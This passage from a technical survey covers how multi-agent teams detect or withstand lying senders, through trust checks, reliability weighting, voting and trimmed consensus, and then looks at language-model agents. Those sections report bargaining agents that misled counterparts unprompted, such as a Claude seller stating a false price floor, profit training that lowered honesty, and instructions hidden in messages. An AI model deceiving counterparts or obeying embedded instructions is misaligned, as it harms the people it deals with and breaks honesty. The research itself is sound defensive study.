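[ max over a′ of Q(o, a′) ] − Q(o, a) ≤ ρ

where ρ is a chosen threshold. If route A really were blocked, it would be worth 0 and route B 4, so a sender that reports "blocked" and takes A leaves a gap of 4. The receiver starts out trusting every sender completely. It raises its trust after a consistent action and lowers it after an inconsistent one, by amounts that grow with the number of such actions so far. Its trust is the probability that it uses the sender's messages.

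Senders have to transmit their observations in readable form. The receiver has to see the senders' actions and know how an honest sender would behave. Piazza and Behzadan assume that all honest agents share one policy, and suggest that agents with different policies could publish theirs.

They tested the check on actions in the coverage task, with one self-interested robot and three cooperative ones, and compared it with a learned filter that rejects messages unlike those it saw in training. At first, both gave about the same protection. The cooperative robots then trained again alongside the liar, and their messages changed. The learned filter stopped helping because honest messages no longer looked like its training data, while the check on actions worked as well as before. However, the check distrusted honest robots more often than it trusted the liar.

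The liar in these tests had not trained against the check. A selfish vehicle choosing between the two routes cannot easily evade it, because to appear consistent it would have to take route B and give up the prize it lied for. A hostile sender, whose only goal is to make the receiver lose, loses little by taking B. In the coverage task, a liar might also look for a false map on which its real next move is still the best one. The check also always comes one step late, because the receiver has to act on a report before it sees the sender's next move.

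### Weighing a message by the action it recommends

Piazza and Behzadan judge the sender, while Yu and colleagues judge each message by whether it helps the receiver act well. In Yu and colleagues' 2024 method, ADMAC, the receiver uses its own observation and a summary of its history to assess each message. For example, a robot that has searched a spot and found nothing can discount a message that the target is there.

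Earlier systems feed all messages into one network, which makes it hard to reduce the influence of any single one. ADMAC keeps them separate. The receiver first scores every action using only what it knows itself. It then calculates a separate set of scores from each message, and a network called the reliability estimator gives each message a weight w between 0 and 1:

total score of an action = own score + sum over messages of (w × score from that message)

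The receiver is more likely to take an action with a higher total score. Suppose the receiver's own scores are 1 for route A and 0 for route B, and the message "blocked" adds −1 to A and 2 to B. At full weight, the totals are 0 and 2, and the receiver takes A with probability 0.12. If the estimator lowers the message's weight to 0.1, the totals are 0.9 and 0.2, and the probability of taking A rises to 0.67.

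To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues leave a third of the messages alone, replace a third with random numbers and alter a third to make the best action less likely. They label a message reliable if it gives an above-average score to the action the receiver would most likely have taken without interference. An altered message can therefore count as reliable and an honest one as unreliable. This target is sensible because a false message that leads to the right action does no harm.

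They tested ADMAC on three tasks with five agents each, altering up to 30% of messages. Overall, its teams finished faster than those using three alternatives, including one trained under attack and one that acts on a consensus of the messages. The estimator was least accurate in the treasure hunt, the task that depended most on communication:

| Task | Messages of the target kind that the estimator found | Share of its findings that were right |
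|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | 87% | 84% |
| Food collection | 90% | 86% |
| Treasure hunt | 79% | 76% |

In the treasure hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs others to collect it. The receiver has no information of its own about the location, so it has little to check the message against. Receivers most need messages that carry information only the sender has, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust with such messages.

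The attacks included random noise and changes calculated from the agents' own networks, by methods not used in the estimator's training. But Yu and colleagues did not train a sender to exploit the finished estimator over a whole episode. They also timed their attacks at random, and Standen and colleagues have since shown that timing has a large effect on the damage.

### Predicting the next message

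A receiver that remembers earlier messages can predict the next one and measure how far the real one departs from it. Hu and colleagues built this into Herald, a module they added in 2026 to teams that had already learned to communicate. The team's own networks stay unchanged. Herald processes each message in the following way:

1. From the receiver's summary of earlier messages, its own current state and the time since it last accepted a message from this sender, Herald predicts the probability of every possible value for each of the message's 33 fields.
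2. It measures how surprising the received values are, and how uncertain the prediction was.
3. A classifier turns these measurements, together with the message and its context, into a trust score.
4. Herald adjusts the score using the other messages that arrived at the same moment, giving more weight to those it trusts.
5. If the final score is below 0.5, Herald discards the message and substitutes its own prediction. It also tells the receiver's network how much to rely on the substitute.

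The second measurement keeps Herald from treating its own uncertainty as evidence of deceit. The surprise of a value is the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability. If Herald has no information about a field with 32 possible values, it assigns them equal probability, so each has a surprise of 3.5, which is no reason for suspicion. If it assigns 97% probability to one value and spreads the rest evenly, that value has a surprise of 0.03 and any other has a surprise of 6.9.

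Herald screens each message before updating its summary, so only a false message that it accepts can distort later predictions.

The tests used a StarCraft II scenario in which 90% of honest messages were lost. With no attack, the team won 52.5% of its games, compared with 57.9% when every message arrived. The attacker either changed some of a message's fields at random, resent an old message from the same sender, or changed the fields that would most disturb the receiver's action. Changing the most disruptive fields did the most harm, and resending old messages did the least because most of their content was still useful. Screening restored much of the lost performance, even when the attacker sent more false messages than in training or took over several agents.

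Screening did not always help. When the attacker changed only 10 of the 33 fields, the team could win more often by accepting the false messages than by screening them, and more often than with no attack. The other 23 fields were correct, and the attacker's messages always arrived, while most honest ones did not. Herald accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so rejecting a false message also discarded its correct fields.

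Hu and colleagues trained and tested a separate screening network for each kind of attack, but a real receiver would not know which network to use. Their strongest attacker knew the receiver's policy and the internal state of Herald's tracker, but aimed to disturb the receiver's action and did not try to avoid detection.

A receiver that relies on prediction may also dismiss the most valuable reports, which are often the least expected. Suppose route A is blocked only one time in twenty, but driving into the blockage now loses 100. Route A is still worth 10 when clear, and B is worth 4. A receiver that dismisses "blocked" as too unlikely always takes A and averages 4.5. If the sender is honest and accurate, a receiver would average 9.7 by believing it. With these stakes, the receiver should take B when told "blocked" unless it is more than 91% sure that the sender would say "blocked" whatever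 it had seen. Whether to ignore a report therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the report is to be false.

### Symbolic message codes

Another way to protect messages is to design a code that is hard to distort. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, replace learned messages with symbolic ones. Every object, attribute and value gets its own long list of numbers, or vector. One operation, binding, combines two vectors into a new one that resembles neither. Another, bundling, adds vectors together so that the sum still resembles each part. With ⊗ for binding and ⊕ for bundling, a message about one vehicle might be

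vehicle 7 ⊗ [ (position ⊗ 3) ⊕ (speed ⊗ 2) ]

To read the position, the receiver reverses the binding with "vehicle 7" and then with "position". The result is a noisy version of the vector for 3, so the receiver looks for the closest match in its dictionary of values.

This works because long random vectors are almost unrelated to one another. The similarity between two of them, on a scale from −1 to 1, is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries, or 0.06 for 256 entries and 0.18 for 32. In Song and colleagues' tests, symbols became confused with 32 entries, while 128 were usually enough for simple tasks and 256 worked better for complex ones. The code protects small differences in value less well because neighbouring values share most of their entries by design.

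Song and colleagues then altered the messages using the receivers' own networks to find the most damaging direction. The table compares their method with CroMAC, an earlier method designed to make ordinary learned messages robust. The figures are success or win rates under the strongest single-step attack:

| Task | Symbolic, no attack | Symbolic, attacked | CroMAC, no attack | CroMAC, attacked |
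|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 4 | 100% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Hallway 5 | 100% | 90.2% | 98.1% | 13.5% |
| StarCraft II, 5z_vs_1ul | 79.0% | 25.1% | 64.5% | 0.8% |
| StarCraft II, 5m_large | 67.2% | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.5% |

The code held up very well in Hallway, a simple task in which agents move along a line, but in StarCraft II performance fell by more than two thirds. One reason may be that the receivers combine the message vectors and feed the result into a neural network without decoding the messages, so a distortion can affect the action even if it doesn't turn one symbol into another.

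The code does not stop a sender that encodes a lie correctly. The vector for "blocked" is valid whether or not route A is blocked, and the code protects it from noise either way. Song and colleagues tested distorted messages but not lying senders. Their code could still help against liars indirectly, because the receiver can compare a decoded message with its own observations or with the sender's actions.

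### Lies that fit everything the receiver knows

Every check on content depends on some difference between false messages and honest ones. The size of that difference sets a limit on what any filter can do. Take everything the receiver knows as given, and let D be the largest gap, over all possible groups of messages, between the chance that a liar's message falls in the group and the chance that an honest sender's does. Then for every filter

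share of the liar's messages rejected − share of honest messages rejected ≤ D

In the two-route example, where route A is blocked half the time, an honest sender with perfect sight says "blocked" half the time. A selfish liar always says "blocked", so D is 0.5. A filter that rejects every "blocked" report stops all of this liar's reports, but also half of the honest ones. The hostile sender, which always reports the opposite of what it sees, also says "blocked" half the time, so D is 0. A filter that uses only the reports themselves therefore can't reject 80% of this sender's reports without also rejecting 80% of honest ones.

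Mitchell and colleagues likewise point out that, with learned messages, no filter that leaves an honest team almost unaffected can catch every attacker, because a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as necessary. Watching for longer does not necessarily help. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes attacks on an agent's observations that remain undetectable in principle even when the attacker can make large changes. The tests that Alon and colleagues use against long-run deception are also limited, since they work only if the sender's behaviour differs from that of every type the receiver knows.

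A false message that gets through can still be harmless if the receiver doesn't depend on it too much. In 2025, Ma and colleagues retrained a team to spread its communication over more channels, so that a false message does less damage even if it isn't identified.

To detect the lie itself, the receiver needs evidence from outside the message, such as a look at route A or a second witness. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a form of this check for agents that share updates to their networks while learning. Tampered updates can bias what the agents learn even if they stay within the range a filter accepts. The agents therefore pass on the updates they receive, so that each receiver gets copies by several paths and can compare them. This exposes tampering on a few of the links, but it can't expose a false report that the original sender gives to everyone,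 because all the copies agree.

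## Combining reports from many senders

If most senders are honest, a receiver can combine their reports so that a few false ones cannot overturn the result, without identifying the liars.

Suppose seven vehicles have seen route A. The honest ones judge it correctly nine times in ten and make their mistakes independently. The liars know the truth and always report the opposite. The receiver believes the majority:

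| Liars among the seven | Chance that the majority is right | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 6.99 |
| 1 | 98.4% | 6.92 |
| 2 | 91.9% | 6.59 |
| 3 | 65.6% | 5.28 |
| 4 | 0% | 2.00 |

With two liars, the receiver still averages slightly more than the 6.5 it gets with one honest informant. With three, it averages little more than the 5 it would get by ignoring all the reports. With four, the honest vehicles can never win the vote.

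For numbers, the median does the same job. If three honest vehicles estimate a delay at 10, 12 and 13 minutes and two liars both say 90, the average is 43 but the median is 13. As long as liars are a minority, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. The average can fall outside that range. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that steers by the average of the coordinates others send, which an attacker can shift by sending extreme coordinates.

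### The Ablated Message Ensemble

Learned messages need not name an action or a quantity, so a receiver cannot take a vote on them directly. It may also have to put several messages together before any of them is useful. The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, gets around both problems by voting on actions:

1. In training, all messages are honest. At each step the receiver gets its own history and k messages picked at random, and it learns to act as well as it can on those.
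2. In use, it runs the trained policy on every possible set of k messages. Each set gives one recommended action.
3. If the receiver has a fixed menu of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If its action is a list of numbers, such as an acceleration in two directions, it takes the median of each number.

Unlike a message filter, AME makes no attempt to judge any single message. It only needs most of the sets to be free of false ones. The table shows the share of clean sets when a receiver gets eight messages:

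| False messages among 8 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 21 of 28 | 35 of 56 | 35 of 70 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 15 of 28 | 20 of 56 | 15 of 70 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 28 | 10 of 56 | 5 of 70 |

With two false messages, most sets are clean only when k is at most 2. A larger k gives the policy more information at each run, but each false message then appears in more of the sets. In very large groups, most pairs are clean as long as fewer than 29% of the messages are false, and most sets of three are clean as long as fewer than 21% are.

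Running the policy on every set is practical for small teams. Nine messages make 36 pairs, so each decision takes 36 runs of the network. A hundred messages and k = 3 would take 161,700. For large groups, Sun and colleagues let the receiver draw some of the sets at random, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability, which can be low. With eight messages, two of them false, the chance that most of five randomly drawn pairs contain no false message is 57%, barely better than the 54% chance for a single pair.

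### What the vote guarantees

Let n be the number of messages the receiver gets and c the largest number that can be false. Sun and colleagues assume that c is less than half of n. The liars may coordinate, know the receiver's policy and replace their messages entirely.

For actions made of numbers, the condition is that clean sets outnumber the rest:

(n − c choose k) > ½ × (n choose k)

Each number in the chosen action then lies between the lowest and highest values that honest sets recommend. Setting k = 1 always satisfies the condition. If honest messages recommend driving at 40 or 50 miles an hour, the receiver drives at a speed between those two.

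For a menu of actions, the winner needs more votes than there are sets containing a false message:

votes for the winner > (n choose k) − (n − c choose k)

With eight messages, two of them false, and k = 2, 13 of the 28 pairs contain a false message. If the winning action gets at least 14 votes, at least one vote comes from a pair with no false messages, so an honest pair recommends that action. The receiver can check this condition at every step by counting votes, provided it knows c.

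This guarantee is limited. Suppose 13 of the 15 clean pairs recommend route B and the other two recommend route A. If the liars can swing all 13 contaminated pairs to A, then A wins by 15 votes to 13 and satisfies the condition, although most clean pairs recommended B. The liars cannot make the receiver do something that no clean pair would recommend, but if the clean pairs disagree, the liars can pick the worst of their recommendations.

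The guarantee for long-run reward follows from the one for a single action. If the winning action passes the vote test at every step, then at every step some set of honest messages would have led the trained policy to the same action. Together, these sets form a run that the policy could have had without an attack. The receiver's total reward under attack is therefore at least as high as the policy's lowest possible total on randomly chosen honest messages. This minimum can be lower than the policy's average total, and running the policy in training gives only an estimate of it.

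With numerical actions, the receiver may take an action that no honest set recommended exactly, so the argument needs another step. Let ε_R be the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, and ε_P the largest total difference in the probabilities of the next state. Then

value under attack ≥ value without attack − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

where V_max is the largest value any policy can have. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound subtracts 100 × ε_R and 9,900 × ε_P from a value that cannot exceed 100. It is therefore informative only when the honest recommendations have almost identical effects.

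### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME mainly on two tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents look for food of their own colour while avoiding poison, and an agent that finds another's food tells that agent where it is. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and tell each other what demand they have seen. The attacks targeted one receiver, which is a harsher test than spreading the same effort over a team.

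The fixed attackers sent random extreme values in FoodCollector, and in InventoryManager they shuffled the demand figures or made popular products look unpopular. The adaptive attackers used reinforcement learning to find the messages that reduced the receiver's reward most.

With k = 2, the guarantee on numerical actions covers up to two false senders in both tasks. AME's reward with one or two false senders was close to its reward with none. Three false senders exceed the guarantee, but AME still did better than the alternatives. An undefended receiver lost much of its reward, and under the strongest adaptive attacks it sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

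A receiver trained in alternation with two learned attackers did no better than the undefended one. The same kind of training had made a simulated running robot far more robust, but in that experiment the false readings had to stay close to the true ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the training could not adapt to the attackers in their experiment, which could replace whole messages.

The tests also confirmed the trade-off in k. In FoodCollector, larger sets raised the reward when there was no attack but also increased the risk from an attack. A receiver that drew a single random pair at each step still did much better under attack than the other methods, even though nearly half of all pairs can contain a false message. One likely reason is that the guarantee assumes a single false message controls the vote of every set it enters, while real attackers had less power. Another is that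 a policy trained on random pairs cannot learn to depend on any particular sender.

### When the majority is a bad guide

AME relies on honest messages containing overlapping information, so that different sets lead to similar actions. This fails when only one sender has seen something important, because each message appears in only a fraction k/n of the sets. With eight messages taken in pairs, that is 7 of the 28 pairs. If one vehicle reports that route A is blocked but the 21 pairs without its message all lead to choosing A, the receiver takes the blocked route.

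Choosing a larger k does not solve this, because a lone witness appears in most of the sets only if k is more than half of n, and a lone liar would then appear in most of them too. A rule that protects the receiver from any one sender also stops it from acting on any one sender's report, unless the remaining votes are scattered. The treasure hunt, the hardest task for Yu and colleagues' method, would also be hard for a majority vote, because only one agent knows where its treasure is.

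Honest disagreement causes a different problem with medians. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half the honest pairs recommend steering left while the other half recommend steering right. The median may be to go straight ahead into the obstacle, even though that action lies within the range of honest recommendations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this range can contain unsafe actions. Taking the median of each number separately can also combine one pair's speed with another pair's direction.

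The limit on the number of liars is the assumption most likely to fail. Sun and colleagues argue that hijacking each channel takes resources and that an attacker who controlled most of them would probably be noticed. But an operator that can easily register new vehicles doesn't need to hijack any channels, because five invented vehicles can outvote four real ones. A shared fault can also create a false majority without any attacker, for example when one misleading road sign fools most of the honest vehicles.

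### Training that spreads reliance

A vote gives every sender the same influence by design. Training can instead spread a team's reliance across its channels. Ma and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called DMAC, which retrains a team against an adversary that blocks the most important channels. The adversary blocks an important channel whenever it can, whereas random selection, as in AME, removes one only occasionally.

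Spreading reliance across channels matters because a limit on the number of false channels does not limit how much each one influences the team. An attacker who took over a few heavily used channels could control much of what the receivers heard, even with well under half of all channels.

Ma and colleagues compared DMAC with AME and with Xue and colleagues' message filter, and report that DMAC kept win rates highest under attack. Even without an attack, the filter lowered one team's win rate to 80.9% by altering correct messages. DMAC makes the team it trains depend less on each channel, but it has no formal guarantee and does not limit what several false channels can do together. A receiver could use DMAC and AME together, since AME works with any way of training the policy.

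### Beliefs that travel through a network

In many networks, agents pass on what they believe instead of what they have seen, a process researchers call social learning. A false report can then influence agents that never hear from the liar, through honest agents that have taken it into account. *Social Learning under Inferential Attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020) works out when such reports lead a whole network to the wrong conclusion.

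The state is one of two possibilities, and it does not change. At each step, agent k makes a new observation ζₖ. It knows Lₖ(ζₖ | θ), the probability of that observation if the state is θ. It then updates its belief μₖ in two stages:

ψₖ(θ) ∝ Lₖ(ζₖ | θ) × μₖ(θ)

new μₖ(θ) ∝ Πⱼ ψⱼ(θ)^wⱼₖ

The first line is Bayes' rule. In the second, the agent raises its own result and each neighbour's result to the power of the weight wⱼₖ it gives that source, then multiplies them together. The weights add up to one, so this is a weighted geometric average.

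A malicious agent replaces Lₖ in the first line with a false version, L̂ₖ, so that evidence for one state counts as evidence for the other. It follows the second line exactly, and because it takes in its neighbours' beliefs, its own beliefs change plausibly.

Taking logarithms turns the geometric average into an ordinary one. Each observation then adds something to the log-odds of the true state, and in the long run the network gives agent k's contribution a weight uₖ, known as its centrality. Centralities add up to one and depend on who listens to whom. If θ* is the true state and θ the false one, everybody's belief settles on θ when

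Σ over honest k of uₖ E[ log Lₖ(ζₖ | θ*) / Lₖ(ζₖ | θ) ] < Σ over malicious k of uₖ E[ log L̂ₖ(ζₖ | θ) / L̂ₖ(ζₖ | θ*) ]

The left side is the honest agents' average pull towards the truth, which is stronger when their observations are more informative. The right side is the malicious agents' pull away from it. If the inequality is reversed, all agents settle on the truth. In both cases, all agents, including honest ones with good observations, become certain of the same state.

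Suppose ten vehicles repeatedly observe whether route A is clear or blocked, and each observation is right nine times in ten. An honest vehicle treats each one as evidence at odds of 9 to 1. One liar reverses the meaning of what it sees and exaggerates it to odds of R to 1. Putting these figures into the inequality, the liar wins if

R > 9^((1 − u) / u)

where u is the liar's centrality. If every vehicle gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours, the required exaggeration depends enormously on position:

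| Liar's position | Centrality | Odds needed to mislead all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Any vehicle, when all are linked to each other | 0.10 | 387 million to 1 |
| Centre of a star | 0.36 | 52 to 1 |
| Outer point of a star | 0.07 | 2.5 trillion to 1 |

A liar at the centre of a star network can overcome nine honest vehicles with a moderate exaggeration. Elsewhere, it needs to report extreme confidence, which the updating rule allows. Ntemos and colleagues prove that one malicious agent can always mislead the network if it is allowed to use small enough false probabilities and knows how strongly the honest agents lean towards each state. The agent does not need to know the true state, but it does need informative observations. If it cannot tell "clear" from "blocked", it can push the network in one fixed direction but cannot always push it away from the truth.

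The suggested strategy for a liar who knows nothing about the network is to give the smallest allowed probability to any observation that favours the state in question. This maximises the expected pull away from the truth but does not guarantee that the lie will succeed.

The formula suggests capping the odds at which any agent can count an observation. With a cap of 9 to 1, a lone liar would need more than half of all the centrality to succeed. Such a cap is difficult to enforce because neighbours see only the liar's resulting belief, which also includes what the liar heard from others. *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning* (2024) notes that malicious agents spread thinly through a network often cannot be identified by their beliefs alone.

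Trained agents have shown similar weaknesses. In *Fake News in Social Networks*, Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) trained ten agents to endorse true claims and oppose false ones, using a private signal and their neighbours' earlier choices. Without interference, the agents came close to the best possible accuracy. An adversary then biased the private signal of one agent, whose choices misled others. The attack worked better when the adversary knew the agents' positions in the network or the strength of their signals, and less well when the agents had trained with the adversary present. *Colosseum* (2026) found that language-model agents' belief in a repeated false claim typically rose in proportion to the number of agents spreading it.

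### Trimming extreme values

A geometric average gives weight to every neighbour's belief, however extreme, whereas trimming discards the most extreme beliefs before combining the rest. The simplest version of trimming applies to agents trying to agree on a number, such as a meeting time. Without trimming, each agent repeatedly averages its own number with its neighbours', so a single agent that refuses to change its number can eventually pull everyone to it.

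*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a rule that prevents this. If up to F of an agent's neighbours may be lying, the agent discards the F highest and F lowest numbers it receives and averages the rest with its own. A false number is kept only if at least F others are as high or higher and at least F are as low or lower. Since there are at most F liars, at least one number on each side is honest. The false number can still influence the average, but it must fall within the range of the honest numbers.

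Trimming also discards honest information, so the network needs extra links, but having many links is not enough. Suppose two groups of ten agents start with different numbers, with everyone in a group sharing the same one. Each agent is linked to everyone else in its own group and to one agent in the other, so it has ten neighbours. With F = 1, each agent discards the only number it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree, even if nobody is lying.

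Whether trimming works depends on how the links are arranged. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. By the 2012 theorem, trimming brings the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the number they agree on then lies between the lowest and highest starting values. It need not equal their average.

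*Community Consensus* (2023) builds on a related rule in which each agent averages its number with the median of its neighbours' numbers. An agent can calculate the median without knowing F, but the guarantee still depends on how well connected the network is. The paper applies this connectivity requirement to parts of a network, so a well-connected community can reach agreement even if the network as a whole does not meet the requirement.

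All these rules are designed for liars at fixed positions. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) shows that ordinary trimming can fail when an attacker moves from one agent to another. An agent the attacker has just left may still hold a corrupted number and unknowingly pass it on, so more than F false numbers can circulate at once.

Trimming has to work differently for beliefs, because each agent must rule out false states as well as agree with its neighbours. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, start from a rule that takes the minimum of beliefs instead of averaging them. Each agent keeps a private belief based only on its own observations. Its public belief in each state is the lowest of its private belief and the public beliefs it and its neighbours held one step earlier, rescaled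 so that its public beliefs across all states sum to one. An agent that can tell a false state from the true one drives its belief in the false state towards zero, and this low value spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

But under the same rule, a liar could make the receiver rule out the true state by reporting a belief of zero in it. The protected version discards the f highest and f lowest of the neighbours' beliefs in each state before taking the minimum. For example, if three neighbours put the chance that A is clear at 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and one may be lying (f = 1), the receiver keeps only 0.8. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours ignores its neighbours and relies on its own observations.

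Mitra and colleagues prove that every honest agent ends up certain of the true state if two kinds of redundancy are present. For each pair of states, at least 2f + 1 agents must be able to tell them apart, unless every agent can, and any group of agents that cannot must include one with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. Computers can check this condition quickly. A lone witness is not enough, for the same reason as in AME.

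Defending against liars may also slow learning. Without liars, the network rejects a false state at least as fast as its best-informed agent would, but with liars it is only guaranteed to be as fast as the slowest honest agent that can reject that state.

In a simulation with nine agents and three states, one liar kept reporting a belief of 0.1 in the true state and 0.45 in each of the others. The honest agents learned the truth under the trimmed rule but never recovered under two standard averaging rules. Although the lie was not especially extreme, it worked against averaging because the liar repeated it at every step and ignored new evidence.

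This guarantee holds whatever the liars send, so it also covers agents that use false likelihoods. Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues object in *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) that the conditions are strict. Each agent has to discard more beliefs as the assumed number of liars grows, so agents with few neighbours may end up cut off from the rest.

### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Trimming still leaves false values some influence. It can also introduce bias, because one agent may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps that agent's value. For teams that learn together by sharing estimates, the usual guarantee is therefore only that they end up near the right answer.

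Lee and Panagou (2026) prove in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that a team can reach the exact answer if the agents are honest and the attacker corrupts only the links between them. If at most F links are under attack in each round of communication, a receiver accepts a relayed value only when 3F + 1 identical copies arrive by different paths. In simulations, the team learned the best possible values, while earlier methods failed under the same attacks.

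A later version, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the result to agents that learn policies and estimate values with linear functions. It allows F corrupted transmissions per time step in total, so as few as F + 1 identical copies can be enough to confirm a message. Suppose F = 1 and four agents are all linked to each other. Each agent gets three copies of every message, one directly and two through the others. One corrupted transmission can spoil only one copy, so any two that match must be genuine.

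For larger networks with F = 1, this version can work if every pair of agents is connected by at least three paths of one or two steps, or by none. More generally, no pair may have some paths but fewer than the required minimum, because the attacker could then make one agent accept the other's messages but not the reverse. This condition can be checked in polynomial time, whereas checking the robustness that trimming needs is coNP-complete, so a fast general method for that is unlikely to exist. This version requires more communication than trimming, since each agent has to relay its neighbours' values as well as send its own.

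These exact guarantees do not hold when agents lie. In these teams, each agent's reward is private and the goal depends on the average reward, so nobody can check whether an agent is reporting its own reward truthfully.

Most of the rules also need a limit on the number of liars or attacked links. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) uses agents' reputations instead of a limit set in advance. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) does not need redundant links. Each robot judges its neighbours using observations of the physical communication channel, which do not depend on what the neighbours say.

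## Misleading messages between language-model agents

Language-model agents write to each other in ordinary language, often for people with different interests. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which about seventy people let agents running on Anthropic's model Claude bargain for them. In a week, the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Anthropic expects such interactions to become more common, but says in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that what they will look like at scale is still very uncertain.

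### What changes when messages are text

A receiver that lists the states that could have produced a report needs a limit on how far the report can be from the truth. Text has no useful measure of that distance. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and two messages with almost no words in common can report the same fact.

Text can also contain arguments and instructions. A message about a blockage on route A can also argue for route B, or order the receiver to take route B and pass the order on. A language model may wrongly treat such content as a command instead of information. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in their survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). The message can then change what the receiver does without changing its beliefs about the routes.

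Blumenkamp and Prorok's robots learned to read messages within one team. A language model, by contrast, learns from text by many writers and is not usually trained against the particular agent it will meet. Researchers therefore can't work out from the rules of the game how far it will rely on a message, and have to measure it.

The right remedy depends on who is behind a misleading message. If an attacker has altered the channel, the receiver can ask the sender to write the message again. If the attacker controls the sender, rewriting the message won't help, but the team may be able to exclude that agent. A self-interested agent is harder to deal with, because nobody has attacked it and the receiver may need it. A buyer can't exclude the seller from a negotiation, so it has to rely on checks or on incentives for honesty.

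### Agents that mislead without instructions

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and bread. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and these limits always left room for a deal. Bargaining lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time. Once the buyer's offer reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The prompts contained no instruction to deceive. In the trials shown below, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew its own limit and the range containing its counterpart's.

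Another model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation, knew both limits and rated the informed agent's honesty. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading claims that were technically true, 2 withholding information without misleading, and 4 helping the other side even against its own interest. The gain is the gap between the two limits, which the price divides between buyer and seller:

| Model playing both sides | Informed seller's honesty | Informed seller's share of the gain | Informed buyer's honesty | Informed buyer's share of the gain |
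|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 28.7% | 1.02 | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28.1% | 1.01 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 32.7% | 1.16 | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 40.8% | 1.26 | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 41.7% | 1.23 | 34.5% |

All five models misled the other side when they had private information, but still got the smaller share. In a trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 claimed it could not go below $2.30.

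The uninformed agents finished ahead here, although game theory predicts that the informed side should usually do better. Their ignorance had the effect of a tough bargaining position. In about two thirds of trials they opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit, though they then conceded more than usual. Informed agents made slightly softer opening offers than when both sides knew everything, and they also conceded more.

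The misleading messages may even have hurt the informed seller. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and left only the offers, the uninformed buyer's advantage with GPT-5.2 fell by about half. Removing them made no clear difference when the buyer was the informed side. In *PieArena* (2026), however, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the gain. A difference of one standard deviation in lying was associated with 1.9 percentage points more. This is a correlation across 3,270 runs, so the lies may not have caused the difference.

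The honesty scores are approximate. One judge, GPT-5.2, gave few agents a score of 0, while a second, GLM 5.2, gave that score to between 10% and 25% of informed agents from three of the models. Both judges gave every model an average below 2 and rated Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest. One of the researchers also rated 20 trials and was stricter than any of the model judges.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents for profit made them less honest. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a buyer or seller and rewarded it only for its own share of the gain. A trained seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's price limits, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money. The trained seller's honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. A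 trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap, and its honesty fell by 0.35 points.

In a separate test without messages, the trained buyer's effect on the price almost disappeared, so its gains had evidently come from what it wrote. The trained seller still got high prices, but it closed deals in only 2.5% of negotiations, compared with 63% when it could write. When one model trained against itself as both buyer and seller, it closed fewer deals than before and the total gain fell.

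### When models misreport, and by how much

The incentive to misreport matters a great deal in simpler games. In the cheap-talk experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, some models added their bias to the true state when they reported it. All of these models reported the exact state when their interests matched the receiver's.

Allocation rules can also make misreporting worthwhile. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents state their preferences and a fixed procedure assigns them partners. Agents that misreported got partners they liked better under the Boston mechanism, which considers everyone's first choices first, but misreporting often left them worse off under another procedure, EADA.

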